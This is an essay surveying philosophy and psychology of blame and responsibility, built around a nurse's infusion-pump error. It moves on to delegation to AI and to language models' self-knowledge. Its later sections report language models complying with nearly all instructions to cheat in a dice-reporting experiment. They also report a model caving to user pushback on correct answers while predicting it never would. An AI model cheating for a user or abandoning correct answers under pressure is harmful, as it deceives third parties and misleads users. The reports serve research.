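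Newer accounts apply the test to the system of blame as a whole. Vargas, who described Jeff the cruel manager, calls his version the agency cultivation model. On this model, a community's practices of holding people responsible are justified because they help people acquire and keep the capacities that moral agency requires. Whether this nurse deserves blame can then depend on what she did and knew, even though the practice itself is justified by its future effects. A hospital that knowingly blamed innocent nurses would teach the others that taking care does not protect them from blame, which would give them less reason to be careful.

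The philosopher Victoria McGeer defends a related account and finds support for it in Strawson. McGeer (2014) describes his defence of responsibility as consequentialist, naturalist about human attitudes, and pragmatist in its attention to everyday practice. Other readers think Strawson considered good effects the wrong kind of reason for resentment.

The nurse's reform poses a difficulty for forward-looking accounts, because blame can hardly make her more careful when she already checks everything twice. A defender can reply that blame would lose its influence if everyone who reformed quickly escaped it. That may well justify the inquiry in reprimanding her, but it explains the family's resentment less convincingly, since they resent her for what she did to him and may not be thinking about future patients.

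### The steps towards blame

Psychologists have studied how people come to blame someone, whether or not the blame is fitting. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish judgements of blame, which concern a person, from judgements of wrongness, which concern an act. People can call an act wrong without giving a reason, but someone who says that a colleague deserves blame must be able to say why. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later description of the same model, connects this requirement with the harm that blame can do to the critic, the wrongdoer and the community. Communities set standards of evidence to limit that harm.

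In their path model, an observer's questions normally come in this order:

1. Did an event violate a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it? If not, the observer may be angry or sad, but has nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? They may justify the act or make it worse.
5. If not, should the agent have prevented the event, and could it have done so?

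An observer asks either the fourth question or the fifth, depending on the answer to the third. In the nurse's case, the patient stopped breathing, the log points to her keystroke, and nobody thinks she meant to harm him. The ward's rules obliged her to make the second check, and she had the capacity to prevent the harm, because the check would have revealed the wrong rate. But she may have skipped the check intentionally. An observer who starts from the skipped check will ask for her reasons, and will judge her less harshly if she was running to another patient than if she wanted an early break.

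People ask these questions in this order by default because it saves effort. Finding out what someone could have done usually takes more information than finding out what her job required, so it makes sense to ask about the obligation first. Sometimes one fact answers several questions at once, as when people hear of a school shooting and don't wonder whether the gunman caused the deaths or whether he meant to.

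Malle and colleagues review evidence for each step. People blame those high in a hierarchy more for failing to prevent bad outcomes, which suggests that obligation matters. In another experiment, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to seat belts, a precaution that could have changed the outcome. Children understand by about age five that it is worse to do something bad on purpose, but they learn which reasons justify an act gradually, between five and nine. However, most of these studies tested a single step, and there was little direct evidence about obligation.

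Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, proposed a rival model in which blame comes earlier. In this model, people immediately react to a harmful event favourably or unfavourably, and an unfavourable reaction leads them to review the evidence in a way that supports blame. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, by Spellman and a co-author, suggests that judgements of blame and causal reasoning may repeatedly shape each other.

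Niemi and Young (2014) point out in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* that rape is a difficult case for the path model, because some observers blame the victim, who has violated no norm against harming others. Malle and colleagues cite a finding that people who dwelt on what a victim could have done differently thought the rape more preventable and blamed her more. This fits the path model's question about capacity, but it does not explain why those observers examined her conduct instead of the rapist's. On Alicke's model, they did so because they were already inclined to blame her. Both models may be right, but about different occasions. The path model is more likely to be true of an inquiry's members if they have to write down their grounds.

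### Outcome luck

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) gives the example of Hal and Peter, who drink at the same bar on a snowy Sunday, drive home drunk, and lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a young girl. In Massachusetts at the time of the paper, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. They behaved equally badly, so the difference in punishment comes from chance in how their actions turned out. This kind of chance is called outcome luck, and it affects how others judge the agent.

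Cushman tested whether ordinary judgements follow the same pattern. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she believes the heat will burn his hand, whether she wants it to, and whether it does. Eight settings, each with eight combinations of these facts, made 64 stories. Volunteers on a website each read eight of them. One group of 160 rated how wrong the agent's behaviour was, and another 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

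| | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believed the act would cause harm | 62% | 50% |
| The agent wanted to cause harm | 21% | 13% |
| Harm occurred | 3% | 22% |

Whether harm occurred barely affected how wrong people thought the act was, but it considerably affected how much they blamed the agent. The exact percentages depend on the stories, in which the agent was either sure of the danger or didn't suspect it, and the harms included burned hands and broken ankles. They could be quite different if the harm were death or the agent only suspected a danger. A further experiment found that people judge permissibility much as they judge wrongness, and punishment much as they judge blame.

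People also blamed Jenny slightly when she neither foresaw nor wanted the burn. Cushman takes this to show that blame does not require an intention. The finding need not conflict with the path model, since some readers may have thought any welder should know that metal conducts heat.

Cushman's later experiments suggest that if a man loosens the rungs of a rival's ladder, but a falling branch breaks the rival's leg before he climbs it, people blame the man less than if the rival had not been hurt. Cushman explains this by two competing processes, one in which people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and another in which they start from an action and consider the state of mind behind it. Identifying the branch as the cause of the injury seems to make people blame the man less, although his action and intention are the same in both cases.

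The nurse who injures her patient and the colleague who skips the same check without harming anyone are like Peter and Hal. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula they are equally blameworthy, but most people would probably blame the nurse more. This may be partly because outcomes affect what people believe about the agent. Someone who hears about the brain damage may conclude that the nurse was especially careless, which *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) calls "backwards inference". But Cushman's stories stated what the agent believed and wanted, so backwards inference cannot easily explain all of his result.

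Peter owes the girl's family a kind of explanation and amends that nobody owes the owner of a tree. This gives the law a better reason to distinguish him from Hal than a judgement of character would. It supports giving them different duties after the crash, but it does not show that Peter deserves more blame, and a prison sentence is hard to defend as a way of making amends.

### Blaming machines

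Researchers began comparing blame for people and machines before AI agents built on language models came into use. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) adapted Cushman's design. In the story, Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or does not. Then the season is dry and many people fall seriously ill, or it is rainy and nobody does. The analysis covered 513 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person read one of the twelve versions, with about 43 people per version.

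Knowledge mattered most, with a partial eta squared of 0.189 for wrongness and 0.219 for blame. (This statistic is roughly the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside.) Whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot made no detectable difference to wrongness (0.001) and only a small difference to blame (0.038). Participants were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as that the employee did. They did not prefer to say that the robot merely "had information" when offered that wording.

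Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, a surprising result that Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. The difference was just significant for a robot that knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and fell short of significance for one that did not (p = 0.078). With so few readers per version and so many comparisons, this is weak evidence that harm reduces blame for robots. The study better supports the more modest claim that, after a harmful outcome, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, whether or not it knew. All of those differences were clearly significant.

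Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people want to avoid a responsibility gap. When someone has been hurt, people look past the robot for a human who is really responsible, which they have less reason to do when nobody has been hurt. Another possibility is that people blame in order to teach, and want to correct the robot when it was merely lucky but whoever deployed it when there was real harm. If the effect is real, it could be dangerous for robots that learn from human reactions, because a robot blamed less after causing harm could learn to prefer risky actions.

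Experiments on human beings offer some support for the idea that people look past the immediate agent. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments in which people held manipulated agents less responsible. The reduction was greatest when the manipulator bypassed the agent's own reasoning, as a drug does in one story. A tourist on a skyscraper drops a pill into a cup of coffee. The drug makes a businessman want to kill someone, and he knocks over a table to kill the man opposite. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded.

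Training gives an AI agent its goals without asking it, so people might see the pump agent as bypassed too. But the tourist planned a murder, and the pump agent's developers did not want anyone to be hurt. How far the comparison holds may depend on what observers think the developers intended.

*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the cause of a failure was uncertain, unlike in the Jarvis story, where it is clear who used the fertiliser. Forty-eight Japanese adults in their twenties each played a money game against a woman, a small robot and a computer. In every round, both players chose to ask for more or give way. A player who asked while the other gave way won 100 yen, and the other won 20. If both asked, each lost 10, and if both gave way, neither won anything. Each partner asked six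 times in ten, in random order. Asking every time would have earned a participant 340 yen, but the researchers had said that the average was 500, so everyone seemed to have done badly.

Participants then rated how far they and their partner had caused the poor result and were responsible for it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the woman's causal role at 4.08 on average and the robot's at 3.42. Participants who credited the robot with more ability to think and plan rated it as less of a cause (r = −0.40) and less responsible (r = −0.43). Those who credited it more with feelings rated it as more responsible (r = 0.34). Neither pattern appeared for the computer.

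Kawai and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to believe that an intelligent robot caused a failure, so they blame themselves. Earlier research found that people assign more responsibility to machines that seem to have more agency, but in cases where the machine had clearly caused the harm. The causation behind the correlations could also run the other way, because participants rated the robot's mind after the game, and those who thought it had cost them money may have decided that it was not very intelligent.

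More recent work suggests that a machine needs to do very little before people see something like a person in it. Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, showed people short videos of pairs of robots that did not look human. In each of five experiments, one robot displayed a single cue, such as learning from experience or reaching a goal by more than one route, and the other did not. Every cue led participants to attribute more of a self to the robot that displayed it, and most also led them to credit it with abilities they had not seen. The experiments did not measure blame. But blame requires an agent, and users who see an AI agent adjust its plans probably have more than enough reason to start asking the path model's questions about it.

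### Whether a robot could take part

People who blame a robot may simply be mistaken about what it is. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that with some possible robots there would be no mistake. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As Strawson held, a responsible agent is one that can meet the demands expressed in a community's practices of praise and blame.
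2. Those practices cannot act directly on an agent's moral reasons, because other people see only behaviour. They work by making wrongdoing unpleasant and good conduct pleasant.
3. They therefore ask only that the agent be sensitive to approval and sanction, and that it behave as the community expects.
4. A robot that reliably followed its community's moral rules would behave as expected, so it would be a responsible agent.

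Gogoshin supports the second step with the case of a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment gives him a new motive to keep promises, because being resented is painful. But the moral reason to help was that he had promised, and that reason would have been just as good if his friend had never found out. In her view, blame conditions people to follow the rule, but their appreciation of the reason has to come from other influences.

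The move from the third step to the fourth has a problem. Human beings need to feel the sting of blame because that feeling makes them comply. Gogoshin's robots comply without feeling it, so they qualify by being reliable. But if one of them broke a rule, blaming it would achieve nothing unless someone then changed the robot, and changing it would mean taking the objective attitude towards it. A robot that adjusted its own conduct in response to disapproval would fit her account of blame better, even if it felt nothing.

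A broader objection is that an agent can perform well without understanding. One pump agent might keep to the ordered rate because a rule forbids exceeding it, and another because it understands what an overdose does to a patient. They would behave alike until a doctor ordered 50 by mistake, and then only the second would have a reason to stop. Gogoshin agrees that full moral autonomy takes more than following rules, but replies that a stricter standard for responsibility would probably exclude many people who now count as members of the moral community.

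Those people understand more than the reply implies. Someone who keeps promises only because he dreads disapproval still knows what a promise is and what his friend loses when he breaks one. Gogoshin also infers too quickly from how blame works to what it is about. People can observe only behaviour, but they use it to find out what someone believed and intended. In Cushman's experiments, the agent's beliefs explained half of the variation in blame. Excuses would also make no sense if only behaviour counted.

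A community could also hold an AI agent to account without deciding whether it understands anything. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer for practical purposes and can divide up. They cite maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. They also imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, a court could seize its funds, as long as the agent had a stable identity through which others could find it.

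A court can arrest a ship without anyone resenting it. The arrest influences conduct because owners who want their ships back have a reason to appear in court. An AI agent without an owner has nobody to appear for it. Seizing its funds might stop it and compensate the victim, but the threat of seizure would make the agent more careful beforehand only if it could take that threat into account.

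## How people attribute responsibility to themselves

People attribute responsibility to themselves in three separate steps: they sense that they did something, judge themselves to be at fault, and take on duties because of it. The nurse went through all three without waiting for an inquiry. She remembered setting the rate on the pump, decided that she had been careless, and by morning felt that she owed the family an apology. The steps don't always occur together. Another nurse might know that she set the rate and see nothing wrong with how she did it. The ward's manager, who was asleep at home, has no sense of having done anything, but she may still think it her duty to apologise.

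### Sensing that one did something

*The obedient mind and the volitional brain* defines the sense of agency as the feeling of being the author of one's actions and of their effects on the world. A common explanation is that the brain compares predicted results with actual ones. When it sends a command to the hand, it also predicts what the movement will feel like and what should follow. If what the person then senses roughly matches the prediction, she feels that she did it. The nurse presses a key expecting a click and a new digit on the display, and both arrive on time. If the digit had appeared before her finger reached the key, the pump would have seemed to act by itself.

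A comparison like this works over very short periods. It can give the nurse the sense that she entered a number, but not that she stopped a man's breathing within the hour. She had to work that out from the display and the patient's condition. Psychologists therefore distinguish the immediate feeling of agency from a judgement someone makes on reflection.

Researchers can ask people how much agency they felt, but *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that the answers may reflect what participants think the experimenter wants. Many researchers prefer an indirect measure called intentional binding, which *Beyond the "urge to move"* describes. A participant watches a clock and reports where its hand was when she pressed a button or heard a tone. In the main condition, her press causes the tone. People then tend to report the press as later, and the tone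 as earlier, than when each happens alone, so the reported times are closer together. Early studies did not find this effect when something else moved the participant's finger or when a magnetic pulse to the brain made it twitch, so binding looked like a sign that people felt they had acted. In a simpler version, participants estimate the milliseconds between press and tone, and researchers take a shorter estimate to mean a stronger sense of agency.

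Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) used this measure in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* to examine the excuse of "only obeying orders". In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants believed they were hurting someone, but the victim was acting. Caspar and colleagues wanted to avoid this pretence. They also wanted to avoid asking directly about agency, since social norms affect how people answer. In two experiments, participants could harm another participant financially or by causing physical pain, sometimes by free choice and sometimes under orders. They gave longer estimates under orders, so the binding was weaker. According to Discover's *Milgram Revisited*, orders also seemed to reduce the brain activity involved in processing an action's outcome.

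A follow-up, *Only giving orders?*, found the same difference whether or not the key press led to a shock. It also tested the commanders, who gave the orders. In the first experiment, they showed weaker binding than agents who chose freely, possibly because they only spoke and did not press a key. In the second, they sent their orders by pressing a key, and their estimates did not differ between the coercive conditions and the one in which the agent chose freely. Orders therefore weakened the agent's binding without strengthening the commander's. If binding measures the sense of agency, a nurse whose manager told her to skip the second check might feel less like the author of the result, while the manager would feel no more like its author.

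Critics doubt that binding measures the sense of agency. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the early studies of involuntary movements had flawed methods, and that later ones found about as much binding when nobody intended the action or its effect. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* adds that binding also occurs when people merely watch someone else act. It even occurs when more than a second separates the action from its effect, which is probably too long for the brain's predictions about a movement.

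These critics think binding comes from perceiving a cause and its effect, whoever or whatever the cause is. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* gives a mathematical version of this idea. People perceive the timing of events imprecisely and have a prior belief about how soon an effect follows its cause. If they believe the press caused the tone, their estimate of the interval moves towards that prior belief, even if the press was involuntary.

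The dispute is not settled. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* reports evidence that binding does not depend on predicting a movement's results, but calls it premature to say whether this weakens binding's connection to the sense of agency. If the critics are right, Caspar and colleagues showed only that orders affect how people perceive the link between a press and a tone. That would still be surprising, but perceiving this link differently is not the same as feeling less responsible for hurting someone.

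The result of the press can also affect binding. *It's Not My Fault* reports weaker binding when an action lost money than when it gained money. People's time estimates were equally consistent for losses, gains and neutral results, which suggests that bad news didn't simply disrupt their timing. People may have a weaker sense of causing results they dislike, though the doubts about what binding measures apply here too.

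Costandi, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Caspar and colleagues think the law should pay more attention to people who give orders. There are good reasons for this, but they rest on the power those people have, not on participants' estimates of milliseconds. A participant who obeyed still pressed the key and caused the harm. A weaker feeling of agency doesn't show that she had less control over her hand or could not have refused. Patrick Haggard, one of the researchers, told Discover that science can clarify how minds work but society has to choose its own rules through the law.

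### Guilt and agent-regret

Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought the driver would and should feel agent-regret, which differs from the regret that anyone who hears about the accident may feel.

Guilt is a response to behaviour that was at fault, whereas *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* describes agent-regret as regretting what one has done while recognising that one was not at fault. In *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck*, MacKenzie describes the standard cases of agent-regret as involving causal but not moral responsibility. The nurse who skipped the check has reason to feel guilty. If she had instead set the pump correctly for a drug that the pharmacy had mislabelled, she would have caused the same injury, but agent-regret would be the fitting response.

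The driver's friends would rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would probably think less of him if he agreed at once and carried on with his day. This is puzzling, because they seem to expect him to feel something that they also try to talk him out of. If he and a passer-by know the same facts, it is not obvious why those facts should give only the driver a reason to feel terrible.

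Williams answered that people cannot detach themselves from everything they did unintentionally and still keep their identity and character as agents. Much of what anyone does has unplanned results, and a person who disowned all of them would have little left to call her own. This explains why the feeling is hard to avoid, but it doesn't show that the feeling is rational. Someone with an irrational fear of harmless spiders treats them as dangerous, whereas the driver need not believe anything false. He killed a child, and the passer-by did not. That difference seems enough to justify a different feeling, though not to settle how strong it should be or how long it should last.

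Agent-regret therefore depends on outcome luck, as other people's blame often does. An equally careful driver has nothing to regret if no child runs into the road. Williams took this to show that luck plays a part in moral evaluation itself. The philosopher David Enoch agrees that agent-regret is appropriate in the driver's case but draws a different conclusion from it.

### Being responsible and taking responsibility

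In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, Enoch (2011) distinguishes being responsible for something from taking responsibility for it. In a weak sense, taking responsibility only means acknowledging a responsibility one already has. In the stronger sense that interests him, a person who was not responsible makes herself responsible by an act of will, much as making a promise creates a new duty.

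The power to take responsibility has limits. Enoch says that he cannot take responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves, whatever he announces, because those acts are too far from his own agency. People also don't need to take responsibility for their own actions (or perhaps their intentions), since they are already responsible for them. Enoch calls the area between these extremes penumbral agency. His examples are the actions of one's country, those of one's young children, and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own actions. He holds that people are not already responsible for these things but can become responsible by taking responsibility, and sometimes have a moral duty to do so.

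On this view, the lorry driver is not responsible for the child's death, but he ought to take responsibility for it. A luckier driver who kills no one has no such duty. Enoch sees nothing paradoxical in this, since luck affects most duties. For example, someone who happens to walk past a drowning man has a duty to help him that people elsewhere do not have. The driver's regret can then be appropriate without luck affecting how good or bad a person he is.

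But it isn't clear what the driver would be responsible for doing. Goetze (2021) explains in *Moral Entanglement* that Enoch builds on the philosopher Marina Oshana's view that agents are responsible for an act if they would owe others a justification for it when asked. Enoch adds duties to apologise and to try to put things right. So taking responsibility for the accident does not mean accepting blame for it.

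Goetze separates three things that people may mean by "taking responsibility". Accepting fault means acknowledging that one is to blame and accepting the treatment one deserves. Assuming obligations means taking on duties one did not have before. For example, if a lecturer volunteers to look after the department's coffee machine, his colleagues may then resent him for leaving it dirty. Fulfilling obligations means doing what one already had a duty to do, such as apologising for an offensive joke. Someone can accept fault and do nothing more, perhaps because guilt has paralysed her. If the nurse lay awake every night but never answered the family's letters, she would be accepting fault without fulfilling her obligations.

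Goetze's main disagreement with Enoch concerns people who are not at fault. Suppose Alex's teenage daughter Betty commits an armed robbery that injures several people, though Alex neither encouraged her nor raised her badly. If he correctly points out that the robbery was her decision, and does no more for the victims than a stranger would, most people would find something wrong with his response. On Enoch's view, Alex has failed to take on certain duties, such as apologising or offering to help. Goetze thinks it more natural to say that Alex had those duties from the start, as Betty's father, and has failed to carry them out. Enoch's act of will would then be unnecessary.

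Enoch argues for keeping a distinction between taking responsibility and having a duty. Suppose the child survives and the lorry driver ought to visit several times in hospital. One driver never goes, and another goes once and never returns. According to Enoch, the first has failed to take responsibility, while the second took it and then failed to live up to it. If both simply had a duty to make several visits, this difference would seem to disappear. Goetze replies that the first driver neglects all of his duty and the second only part of it.

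The reply explains one difference between the drivers but may leave out another. A single visit could lead the child to expect more, and the second driver would then be letting her down in a way the first is not. But this does not show that the first driver had no duty to visit until he chose to accept one. The case of the ward's manager supports Goetze's view even more strongly, because answering to families is part of her job and she can hardly be free of that duty until she decides to accept it.

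Goetze accepts part of Enoch's account and thinks that each kind of taking responsibility suits some cases. The right kind depends on moral entanglement, meaning how closely a person's identity and agency are connected with what happened. If Alex had told Betty to commit the robbery, he should accept fault. He did nothing wrong, but as a father he still has duties to fulfil. A citizen who has always ignored politics may first need to take on duties concerning their country's unjust war. An expatriate with few remaining ties to that country may have no such duties.

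These judgements are plausible, but they mostly don't come from the scale. Goetze accepts that the degree of entanglement can be hard to judge and that intuitions about such cases vary. Entanglement could also be used to ask too much of people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people expected Muslims in general to answer for a few extremists. Goetze considers this demand inappropriate but has not yet worked out why. An account of entanglement needs to explain why sharing a nationality with wrongdoers can create duties when sharing a religion with them does not.

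According to *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility* (Boll, 2024), philosophers now ask whether anyone can intelligibly take responsibility for accidents, other people's actions, historical injustices and the results of AI systems.

### Claiming too much

People can also be wrong about what they did. In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly separately asked the partners in married couples how far each was responsible for various household activities. For most activities, the shares the partners claimed added up to more than 100%, so they could not both be right. For example, a wife might claim 70% of the cooking and her husband 50%.

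Ross and Sicoly thought that memory explained much of why partners claimed too much responsibility. A husband remembers the meals he cooked better than those he only ate, so his own contributions come to mind more easily when he estimates his share. Vanity does not explain all the results, because partners also claimed too much responsibility for unwelcome things such as causing arguments. When a couple's claims add up to more than 100%, at least one partner must have claimed too much, but the total does not show which one or what the true shares were.

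The nurse and the pharmacist might make the same mistake. If each mostly remembers their own part in the overdose, each may feel responsible for most of it. They could not both be right, because these shares, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, are meant to add up to 100%.

People can even claim responsibility for events they played no part in. Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, gave people a reaction-time task on a computer and then accused them of damaging the computer by pressing the wrong key. None of them had pressed it, and all denied doing so at first. Some had worked at a fast pace and others at a slow one. A woman secretly working with the experimenters then said that she had, or had not, seen the participant press the key.

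People who had worked fast and faced a false witness were more likely to sign a confession than those who had worked slowly and faced no witness. They were also more likely to come to believe that they had caused the damage, and to invent memories that fitted this belief. Signing a confession does not by itself show that someone holds herself responsible, since she may sign just to end an unpleasant conversation. The participants who came to believe the accusation did attribute the damage to themselves, and for some of them an invented memory then seemed to confirm it.

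People probably accept that they hit a wrong key more readily than they would accept that they committed a murder, because hitting a wrong key is a small accident that anyone could fail to notice. But it is very close to what the nurse believes she did. In the version of her story in which she keyed in 5 and the pump's motor ran fast, she was also working quickly and had little reason to remember each key. If a colleague claimed to have seen her enter an extra zero, the nurse might come to remember doing so. An inquiry that relied on her confession could then blame her for a fault in the motor.

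### Delegating to a machine

People may take too little responsibility for a task they give to a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and had to report each result. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in US cents, so they could earn more by lying.

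In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. The control group reported the rolls themselves. The other three delegated the reporting to a simple program, and each group instructed it in a different way. In the second study, with 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The table gives the approximate share who were honest, which was similar in both studies. For the second study, the delegation rows count only those who chose to delegate.

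| How the rolls were reported | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports, from honest to always reporting a 6 | 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues predicted that people would be less honest when they could choose training data or a goal, because they could then get the machine to cheat without telling it how. People who want to think of themselves as honest may find that easier than writing "if the roll is 2, report 6". The prediction was correct, but the figure for the dial may partly reflect how the study sorted people into honest and dishonest. The dial had seven settings and only full accuracy counted as honest, so someone who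 set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. However, the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported rolls instead, so the sorting cannot be the whole explanation.

Nobody had predicted that about a quarter of the people who wrote rules for the machine would cheat, compared with one in twenty of those who reported for themselves. Deniability does not explain this well, because the rule-writers had to spell out every false report and could hardly claim not to know what the machine would do. Having somebody or something else make the false report may be enough to make people cheat more.

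The agent can also be a human being. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. By their own account of what they wanted, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. A fourth study used a tax game, in which people declared their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. People therefore seem more willing to cheat through an agent than in person, but only slightly more willing, if at all, to cheat through a machine than through another person when they use the same kind of instruction.

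The agents' behaviour differed much more. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, depending on the game, even though they could earn a bonus for doing so. In the dice game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The human refusals also contrast with the results of the experiments on obedience. A written request from an absent stranger is easier to refuse than an order from someone in the room, and the human agents knew that they would have to report the false number themselves.

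Köbis and colleagues tried to measure whether delegation makes people feel less responsible. At the end of the first study, participants rated on seven-point scales how guilty they felt about the bonus and how responsible they felt for the choices made in the task. The later studies included similar questions. Köbis and colleagues report that they found no clear interpretation of the answers. That people feel less responsible when they delegate is therefore only an inference from the measured increase in cheating.

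The inference is reasonable, but the cheating rates have another possible explanation. Köbis and colleagues describe the moral cost of cheating as seeing oneself as dishonest or being seen that way by others. Someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" may hold herself less responsible, or she may expect other people to find her dishonesty harder to prove. The cheating rates fit either explanation. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a finding that people cheat about three times as much when they interact with a machine instead of a person, which suggests that a human audience affects cheating even without delegation.

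The same paper found that delegation can also improve behaviour in a collective risk dilemma, where members of a group must together contribute enough to avoid a loss that would affect them all. So delegation does not simply release people from moral restraint, and its effect probably depends on the task and on what they have to decide in advance. In the last two studies by Köbis and colleagues, after trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. This included a majority of those who had cheated.

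## Whether language models can attribute actions to themselves

An AI agent that writes "I set the rate too high, and I am sorry" may not mean it. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models learn from text in which people describe their own minds, so they can talk as if they introspect whether or not they do.

Researchers have tested four abilities that bear on whether a model could mean such a sentence. For each ability, the evidence has to rule out an easier way of producing the right words.

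| What the model does | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Recognises its own output | It picks out its own text even when another model's text is just as good |
| Reports its tendencies | Its reports predict its behaviour better than general knowledge of AI systems does |
| Tells an output it intended from one that someone put in its mouth | Its answer depends on what it had been about to say, even if the visible text stays the same |
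| Admits a fault | It admits what it did wrong and does not admit what it didn't do |

### Recognising its own output

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, showed models two answers to the same request and asked which one they had written. They ran this test and several variants on 13 to 21 models, using 250 requests for summaries, conversation, safety advice and code. They showed each pair in both orders, so a model could not raise its score by favoring the first answer.

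When St. Amand and colleagues asked models which of two answers was their own, many scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but it seems they often did so by claiming the better answer. They were nearly always right when the other answer came from a model ranked much lower on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, but did worse than chance when it came from a higher-ranked model. The researchers also asked which answer was better, and scores on the two questions were closely related (R² between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the kind of text).

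Quality probably doesn't fully explain the results. A regression suggests that in the main test 21 of 23 model configurations would beat chance against an equally ranked rival, and for 17 of them the margin of error excluded chance. But few models were ranked closely enough to check this directly.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) reached a more negative conclusion with a harder test, in which ten models saw one text at a time and judged whether they had written it. A model that always denied authorship would have been right about 90% of the time, and most models did worse. When they had to name which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than guessing. St. Amand and colleagues think differences in format explain much of the disagreement between such studies.

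Models also respond differently to their own text without being asked about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain five models were about each next word as they read various answers. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants, didn't show it. This looks like familiarity, which need not include any thought about who wrote the text.

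Familiarity would hardly help the pump agent, because the command "50" has no style to recognise. The agent would have to find the command in a log and work out that it was the agent in the entry. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, illustrates the last step with an example from the philosopher John Perry, who sees that someone in a shop is leaving a trail of sugar and then realises that he is the one making the mess. Similarly, an agent could know that instance 7 overdosed the patient without knowing that it is instance 7.

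### Reporting its tendencies

Early evidence suggested that models know their own tendencies. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did, and their predictions changed when their behaviour changed. Lindsey describes a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions and then asked them to describe their attitude to risk. The models called themselves risk-seeking, although, as Ward notes, the training data never mentioned the trait.

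Training can give a model a disposition that the model can then describe. It is less clear whether it does this by looking inward. Lindsey reports that Song and colleagues object to the first kind of result because models predict other models better the more similar they are, and a model is most similar to itself.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own tendencies when nobody has deliberately trained those tendencies into them. They used nine evaluations to measure how often models showed behaviours such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policies, and asked the models to predict their own rates. One evaluation measured how often a model gave in when users pushed back against its correct answers to exam questions. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject, but it did, and more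 often in some subjects than in others.

The table shows how closely various predictions matched a model's behaviour across situations, averaged over models and evaluations. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| Information available | Whose behaviour the question was about | Who answered | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model's own | The model | 0.04 |
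| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | The model | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model's own | The model | 0.19 |
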